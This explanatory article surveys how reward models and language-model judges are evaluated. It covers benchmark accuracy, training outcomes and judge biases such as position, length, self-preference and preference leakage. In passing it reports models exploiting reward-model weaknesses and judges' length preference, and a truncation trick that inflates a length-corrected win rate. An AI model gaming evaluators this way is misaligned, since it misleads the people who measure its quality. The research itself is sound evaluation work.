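The first widely used test of reward models' accuracy was *RewardBench* (2024). Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so random scores would give an accuracy of 50%. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. In one kind of reasoning item, the chosen answer is working code and the rejected one contains a bug.

Strong reward models came to score around 90% on the original RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In most of its six domains, a reward model must score the correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The "precise instructions" domain tests whether a reward model can recognize answers that follow constraints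 such as "Answer without the letter u", and "focus" tests whether it can recognize answers that address the user's question. "Ties" uses prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these prompts, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly favoring one correct answer over another.

These are some of the best results in the paper, from June 2025. The last two columns are general language models acting as judges.

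| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

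Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of the drop comes from the format, because RewardBench 2 usually compares a correct answer with three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would score the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

Both benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is correct, safe or on topic, which is not the same as whether people like it. The labels also depend partly on other language models. For the factuality items, GPT-4o judged which answers were accurate, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed.

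### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a set of tests called Preference Proxy Evaluations and compared them with real users' votes. They took 8,000 prompts, most from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. They generated 16 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and scored all of them with nine leading reward models. Each reward model's top answer became the preferred answer in a training pair. The rejected answer came from a random position in that reward model's ranking, with the same random draw used for all nine.

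The researchers built nine datasets that differed only in the reward model used to make them. They used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each, then put the nine tuned models on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

In the table below, accuracy is the share of 16,038 earlier Arena votes that the reward model predicted correctly. Those votes compared 20 well-known models. The rank correlation measures how closely the reward model's ranking of those 20 models matched the users' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows the Arena score of the Llama model trained with that reward model.

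| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation over 20 models | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *None (Llama before DPO)* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
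| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The highest- and lowest-scoring tuned models were 44 points apart, which means the higher one wins about 56% of votes between them. Four of the nine tuned models scored slightly below the model they started from, although the margins of error, about 10 points either way, overlap.

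Accuracy on the earlier Arena votes was the best predictor of the final scores, with a correlation of 0.77. This rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst. They suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. Accuracy on answers with checkable correctness was a somewhat weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most useful subject. The rank correlation over 20 models barely predicted the final scores. Reward models that did better on RewardBench tended to produce language models with lower Arena scores.

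Nine reward models are too few to estimate these relationships precisely. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.77 from nine points is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also found this correlation after comparing many measures. The best predictor came from the same website as most of the training prompts and all of the final votes, so it may work less well for other users.

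The negative result for RewardBench does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models for their popularity and high RewardBench scores, and small differences near the top may reflect tuning to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues later found a sign of such tuning when scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained.

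### Accuracy and regret

Votes can show that one tuned model is better than another, but they don't show how much better it would have been with a perfect reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured this loss by treating one reward model as the truth, as Gao and colleagues had done to study over-optimization. They call the loss policy regret, "policy" being the reinforcement learning term for the language model in training. If $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward of model $\pi$'s answers, then

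$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest true rewards that any model could reach within the same KL divergence from the start. Regret is 0 for the best possible model and 1 for the worst.

Nobody can find the best possible model, so Wen and colleagues compared two training runs with identical settings to estimate the loss in true reward from using an imperfect reward model. One run optimized the true reward and the other optimized the imperfect reward model. If the first raised the true reward from 1 to 3 and the second raised it from 1 to 2.5, the second achieved 75% of the first run's gain.

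In one study, researchers trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and evaluated the other nine against it, which gave 90 combinations. More accurate reward models generally led to less regret, meaning a smaller shortfall from the possible gain in true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain achieved was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret, especially with PPO.

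The choice of test items affected how well accuracy predicted regret. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when measured on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, probably because training moves the model toward high-scoring answers, where errors matter most. Collecting more answers per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same labeling budget, which supports the four-answer format of RewardBench 2.

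These ten reward models differed mainly in how noisy they were, because their label errors were random. Reward models from different developers also differ systematically, such as in how they score long answers, so in practice those with equal accuracy may differ more than these did.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO and similar algorithms also use the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of those gaps through reward variance:

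$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the language model writes to the same prompt. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the language model's likely answers.

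Suppose a language model writes three answers to a prompt equally often. One is good, one is fair and one is bad.

| Answer | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.48 | 0.2 |

P orders all three pairs correctly, while Q gets one wrong by scoring the bad answer above the fair one. In a simple model where each answer has its own adjustable weight, training raises an answer's weight at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For the good answer, that rate is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.52-0.50)\approx 0.007$ with P and $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9-0.4)\approx 0.167$ with Q, so the good answer's weight rises 25 times as fast with Q, even though Q is the less accurate reward model.

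Multiplying P's scores by 25 would close the gap, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it gives different scores to answers that the language model rarely writes but similar scores to the ones it usually writes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

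Variance also depends on the language model. P might give clearly different scores to another model's answers, so no reward model is best for training every language model. In an experiment with four public reward models and several language models, the most effective reward model depended on which language model was being trained.

To test the main argument, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a simpler relative of PPO. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. One of the reward models they used for training ordered every pair of answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but they had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.11. Five others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly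 more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. At first, some of the less accurate ones worked better than training directly on the true reward, but with longer training their gains leveled off sooner and could reverse.

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the experiment included a reward model designed to be accurate but slow. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In the experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

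*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some reward-model errors can speed up training. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time, and bad ones otherwise. With true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the mediocre answer's weight initially grows about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's because the model writes it much more often. Training can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this and leads the model directly to the excellent one.

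### When test accuracy predicts the result of training

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in both uses of a reward model. For best-of-16 sampling, they used 113 reward models to choose among answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen answers' average result on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

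For PPO, they trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The average was 54.1 before PPO. It rose to between 59.5 and 60.7 with every reward model that came from the Tulu family, shared the language model's training prompts and scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark. The best result came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Reward models with much lower benchmark scores led to worse results, and one that scored 6.1 lowered the average to 38.0. A low benchmark score therefore helped predict a poor result, but beyond a moderate level a higher score brought no further gain.

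Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score (72.9) was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but the language model trained with it using PPO reached only 54.5. This reward model had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Others with the same starting model also did poorly, and changing the KL penalty did not eliminate the gap. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

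Later tests fit this pattern. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that the rank correlation between accuracy and the true gain was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that their theory marks as probably harmless usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with results after training. On one of the three benchmarks, a score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone, which varied only between 73% and 76%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, predicted the ranking of reward models after PPO better than two older tests, but its rank correlation was only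 0.37.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard's difficult requests. A reward model's weaknesses mattered more than its RewardBench score. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by lengthening answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

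*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger correlations, above 0.8, between the results of a different test and win rates after PPO. The test measured whether a simple classifier could detect qualities such as correctness and harmlessness from a reward model's internal activations. The ten reward models were trained on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, so they probably differed more in overall quality than a group of leading reward models would. Almost any reasonable test can separate good models from bad ones across such a wide range. Choosing among several good reward models is harder, and accuracy has been a weak guide for that choice.

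### Choosing a reward model to rank finished models

A reward model needs different properties for ranking finished models than for training them. For example, reward variance doesn't affect win rates, which depend only on which answer scores higher. The compressed reward model that trained Pythia slowly would therefore produce the same win rates as the true reward.

In Frick and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the users' ranking of the 20 models better than any other reward model, yet the Llama model trained with it was among the least popular. The reward model also had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, 56.6%. A rule that simply favors longer answers was more accurate, at 59.8%, but the correlation between its ranking of the models and the users' ranking was only 0.34.

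An inaccurate reward model can still rank models correctly if its errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a reward model gives the higher score to the answer they prefer 57% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The reward model will then score A higher on $0.6 \times 0.57 + 0.4 \times 0.43 = 51.4\%$ of prompts. This ranks the two models correctly, but distinguishing 51.4% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 prompts.

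Suppose a second reward model overrates B's longer answers. It agrees with people on 80% of the prompts where they chose B, but on only 50% of those where they chose A. Its overall accuracy is higher, at 62%, but it scores A higher on only $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 38\%$ of prompts, so it ranks B, the worse model, first. Testing on more prompts would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

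Length bias probably explains some of the real differences. On pairs where users chose the shorter answer, InternLM2-7B-Reward's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 45.8%, while the Skywork model's barely changed, from 56.6% to 54.5%. But length bias does not explain all the differences, because Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B also kept most of its accuracy on those pairs and still ranked the 20 models poorly.

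A high rank correlation over 20 varied models is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a reward model can tell which of two versions of the same model is better when one was tuned with DPO and the other with PPO. The two versions may differ much less in quality than the 20 models do, and their answers may be unlike the ones in the test. In the experiment with Pythia, a reward model trained only on answers from an existing dataset was 76% accurate on that kind of answer and 59% on Pythia's own.

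Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked answers from its own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model may therefore give a tuned Llama model a small advantage over a tuned Qwen model. Most of that advantage should cancel out in a comparison of DPO and PPO if both start from the same model.

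## How language-model judges compare answers, and their biases

Researchers can change a language-model judge's criteria by editing its prompt, whereas a reward model would need retraining. The judge can also explain its verdict, but the explanation can be plausible even when the verdict is wrong. Judges also have biases large enough to change which of two preference-tuned models appears better.

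### From prompt to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that many later studies follow. The judge's prompt begins with instructions to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge is also instructed to ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names. The user's question and the two answers, labelled A and B, follow. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for "A is better", "B is better" or "tie".

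The judge might choose the short, safe answer about freezing cooked rice when it comes first. A second run presents the same two answers in reverse order. If the judge chooses the short answer again, that answer wins. If it chooses the long one, the verdict depended on the order, and Zheng and colleagues record a tie. Another option is to run each comparison once with the order chosen at random, which takes half as many runs. Over many prompts, an order bias then affects both models about equally, though it still makes individual verdicts wrong.

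How ties are counted can greatly change a win rate. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, showing it each pair in both orders. Haiku chose its own answer both times on 51.8% of prompts and Llama's both times on 1.8%. On the remaining 46.4%, its choice changed with the order, so the result was a tie. Haiku's win rate is therefore 51.8% if ties count as losses, 75% if they count as half a win, and 96.6% if they are excluded.

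The wording of the criteria matters too, so Rafailov and colleagues tried two GPT-4 prompts for judging summaries, one of which added concision as a criterion.

### Choosing between answers or scoring each one

A judge can also score each answer separately, usually from 1 to 10. This removes order bias and needs fewer calls. Comparing every pair of ten models on 80 questions takes 3,600 calls, or 7,200 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring every answer takes 800.

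The disadvantage of scoring answers separately is that small differences disappear. If both rice answers score 8, the result is a tie, even though a side-by-side comparison might reveal the difference in safety. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's separate scores produced more ties than its pairwise choices, but when both methods produced a winner, it was the same one at least 95% of the time. The researchers expected separate scores to shift more than pairwise choices if the judge model changed, so an average of 7.9 from one judge is hard to compare with a 7.9 from another.

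Whether a judge is more accurate when it compares two answers or scores them separately may depend on the model. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites results on RewardBench in which GPT-4o identified the better answer 90.5% of the time when it saw both answers together and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Smaller models tended to do better with separate scores.

### How the opponent shapes a win rate

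A very weak or very strong opponent makes differences between models hard to detect. Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula holds and model C is half a point better than model D. Their win rates are 73% and 62% against an opponent one point below C, but 99.3% and 98.9% against an opponent five points below C. Detecting the same difference in quality against the weaker opponent would take far more prompts.

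*MindTailor* shows how much a system's win rate can depend on the competing replies and the judge. Han, Cho and Bak (2026) tested a system that writes emotional-support replies. When the system ran on Google's Gemini, GPT-4o mini chose its replies over those from ordinary prompting 98% of the time, but over those of a rival system only 51% of the time. When the system ran on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its win rate over ordinary prompting was 75% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 56% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

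The choice of opponent can even reverse a ranking if models have different strengths. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for advice, and model C writes better code while model D gives better advice. Against an opponent that gives terrible advice, both models win almost every advice prompt, so the ranking depends mainly on the code prompts and C ranks first. Against an opponent that writes terrible code, D ranks first. Comparing a DPO model directly with a PPO model avoids this problem.

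### Agreement with people in the MT-Bench study

MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a new version in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no fine-tuning, to GPT-4. The researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared them with the verdicts of language-model judges. They also used 3,000 votes by members of the public on Chatbot Arena.

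Agreement here means the probability that two randomly chosen evaluators give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first question of each pair, and all the judges compared answers side by side.

| Evaluators | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
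| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude v1 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The study's best-known finding, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, excludes ties. The researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped, so those verdicts are excluded too. On MT-Bench, this left 859 of the 1,343 votes used to assess GPT-4. The exclusion most helps judges whose verdicts often change with answer order. Without ties, Claude v1 agrees with Arena votes almost as often as GPT-4 does, but this covers only 1,475 of its 3,062 comparisons, against 1,944 of 3,066 for GPT-4.

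GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another, but this does not make it a better judge than a person. Suppose 90% of people prefer the same answer on every question. Two randomly chosen people agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), while a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time. A judge can exceed the rate of agreement between people and still make mistakes that the majority would not.

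When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably overlooked something, but others may have been swayed by a fluent argument, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

When ties were excluded, agreement also rose with the difference between the models' win rates, from about 70% when the rates were similar to nearly 100% when they were very different. The lower figure is the better guide for DPO and PPO versions of the same model, which are usually similar in quality.

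### Position

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of similar answers. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. Most of the verdicts that changed favored whichever answer came first.

The explanations changed along with the verdicts. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it called whichever answer came first "more detailed" and found supporting examples each time. Part of Claude v1's bias toward the first answer came from the label "Assistant A" rather than the answer's position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, the share of verdicts biased toward the first answer fell from 75% to 11%. They suspected that position bias came from the training data or from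 the models' left-to-right processing of text, but did not test either explanation.

Newer judges still sometimes change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. It tested eight recent models as judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of answers that differed almost only in the position of the advertisement. Swapping the answers produced an inconsistent verdict 31% of the time on average, ranging from 24% for Grok 4.1 to 44% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

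The direction of the bias has also changed. When these judges chose the version they preferred overall, six of the eight tended to pick the second answer and only Llama 4 Maverick tended to pick the first. GPT-5.4 had no clear preference for either position, but swapping the answers still produced inconsistent verdicts in 13% of cases with labeled advertisements and 23% with unlabeled ones. A judge can therefore look unbiased on average and still be sensitive to order in individual comparisons.

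Both experiments used nearly equal answers, where order is most likely to affect the verdict, so the rates should be lower when one answer is clearly better. But preference-tuned versions of one model often write similar answers. Swapping the order keeps position bias from favoring either model, but it doesn't show which answer is better when the two verdicts conflict. These conflicts produce more ties, so researchers need more prompts to find a difference.

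Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three worked examples to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They kept the original prompt, partly because greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy.

### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability and validity need separate tests, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw the same prompt but be correct about half the time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both for two small open models used as judges. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

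| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human scores | Average error in points | Average overrating in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.28 | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.34 | 18.6 | 9.5 |

Any two people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97, so the disagreement did not come from the human ratings. The judge with the more repeatable scores was also the less accurate one. Tiwari's answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, and both judges were small, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well a leading model would judge good answers. With any judge, however, repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. Averaging the scores from several runs of the same prompt reduces random variation but does not change a constant error, such as overrating by 23 points.

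### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward padding. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of each list before the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 was less resistant to longer answers when the extra length contained new material. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the instructions again, either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Against its ordinary answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones had a win rate of 64.3%.

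Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ wins} \mid x) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under evaluation, $b$ is the opponent, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$. The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ measures how much better the model is in general. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, making an already very long answer longer has little further effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently.

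Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change older results. They then drop the length term and average over the instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

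As an invented example, suppose that $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$ and $\phi_{m,b}=0.8$, leaving out instruction difficulty. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term adds about 0.61 and the predicted win rate is 55%. Without that term, the predicted win rate is 40%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.07$), so the evidence that the correction improves agreement with people is weaker than the evidence that it reduces sensitivity to length.

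The correction lowered the scores of preference-tuned models the most. A Mistral model trained with DPO, with each answer chosen from 16 samples, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the hypothesis that open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

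The regression removes the estimated effect of length whether a longer answer won because it was padded or because it contained a necessary step. Some sensitivity to length also remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that asking a DPO-tuned Llama model for different lengths moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

The correction also created a new weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the result to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected figure.

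### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did. For Claude v1, the difference was about 25%. They had too little data to establish a bias. Many other studies only count how often a judge prefers its own answers, without comparing its choices with people's. This count is misleading because a strong model's answers may be better than the others.

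Chen and colleagues separate the two explanations by adding a "gold" judgment, which stands in for real quality. They assume that judge A's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a bias. If $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between A's answer and a rival's, and $b_A$ is A's bias toward its own answer, then A chooses its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta+b_A)$. An unbiased judge would choose it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The bias measure, which they call the DBG score, is the average difference:

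$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b_A)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

In practice, a model's self-preference is the win rate it gives itself minus the win rate it gets from the gold judgment, which is a vote by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated itself, giving itself a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judgment gave it 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' ratings would have wrongly suggested that Qwen favored itself.

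Large models mostly had small DBG scores. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 2.1 percentage points and the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 41.7. The larger figure is probably due more to poor judging than to favoritism. A model that small should lose almost every comparison with a 70-billion-parameter one, but if it judged by guessing at random, it would still award itself about half the wins and have a DBG score near 50 without any preference for its own answers.

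The gold judgment is also imperfect. It matched human choices on 74 of 100 test comparisons, and it can't reveal a bias that its three models share with the judge under test. Human ratings would be a better reference, but they would cost much more.

Part of self-preference comes from familiar style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style while keeping the content, and excluded DeepSeek-V3 from the gold vote for this experiment. In one pairing, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting doesn't remove the bias completely, and it would also erase style differences that people may care about. A simpler precaution is to choose a judge that wrote none of the answers.

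Self-preference need not change a ranking when the models are far apart. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and all three judges produced the same order. Mistral Large gave itself a 45.5% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, while the GPT-4 Turbo judge gave it 32.7%. Mistral Large also gave the other three challengers win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so self-preference explains only part of the difference.

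### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor a model trained on the judge's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in their paper of the same name. When one language model writes or labels the training data for another, it passes on some of its style and format. If the same model, or a closely related one, later acts as the judge, it may reward that style and format even where they don't make an answer better.

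In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of answers to fine-tune a separate copy of a smaller "student" model. They then had the three large models judge the students against one another. For the students of models $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

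where $W_{ii}$ is the win rate that model $i$ gives its own student and $\bar W_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. A score of zero means that, on balance, the judges don't favor their own students.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the students were evenly matched on average, each judge would have given its own student about 62% of wins, while the other judge would have given that student only 38%. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so the problem did not appear in every pairing.

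With the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing, the researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data and how the student learned from that data.

| How the judge and the student's training data are related | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers used for SFT | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
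| A more distant relative wrote them (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |
| The judge labeled the pairs used for DPO | 5.2% |

The DPO row covers the common practice of using a GPT model to label the preference pairs and later grade the model trained on them. The leakage is smaller than with SFT, probably because the student learns only which of two answers the judge preferred, rather than copying the judge's text. For evenly matched students, a score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 53% from one judge and 47% from the other. That gap is as large as many reported differences between tuning methods, but the estimate comes from one pair of judges and one small student model.

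Leakage matters less if every method being compared was trained on the same labels, because they all benefit. But it can distort a comparison between a DPO model trained on GPT-4's labels and a PPO model whose reward model was trained on human labels.

The judges did not seem to recognize their students' writing, since they did about as well as chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify it. A small text classifier, however, could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later version of the experiment, rewriting the answers to neutralize their style reduced the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style accounted for a good part of the effect.

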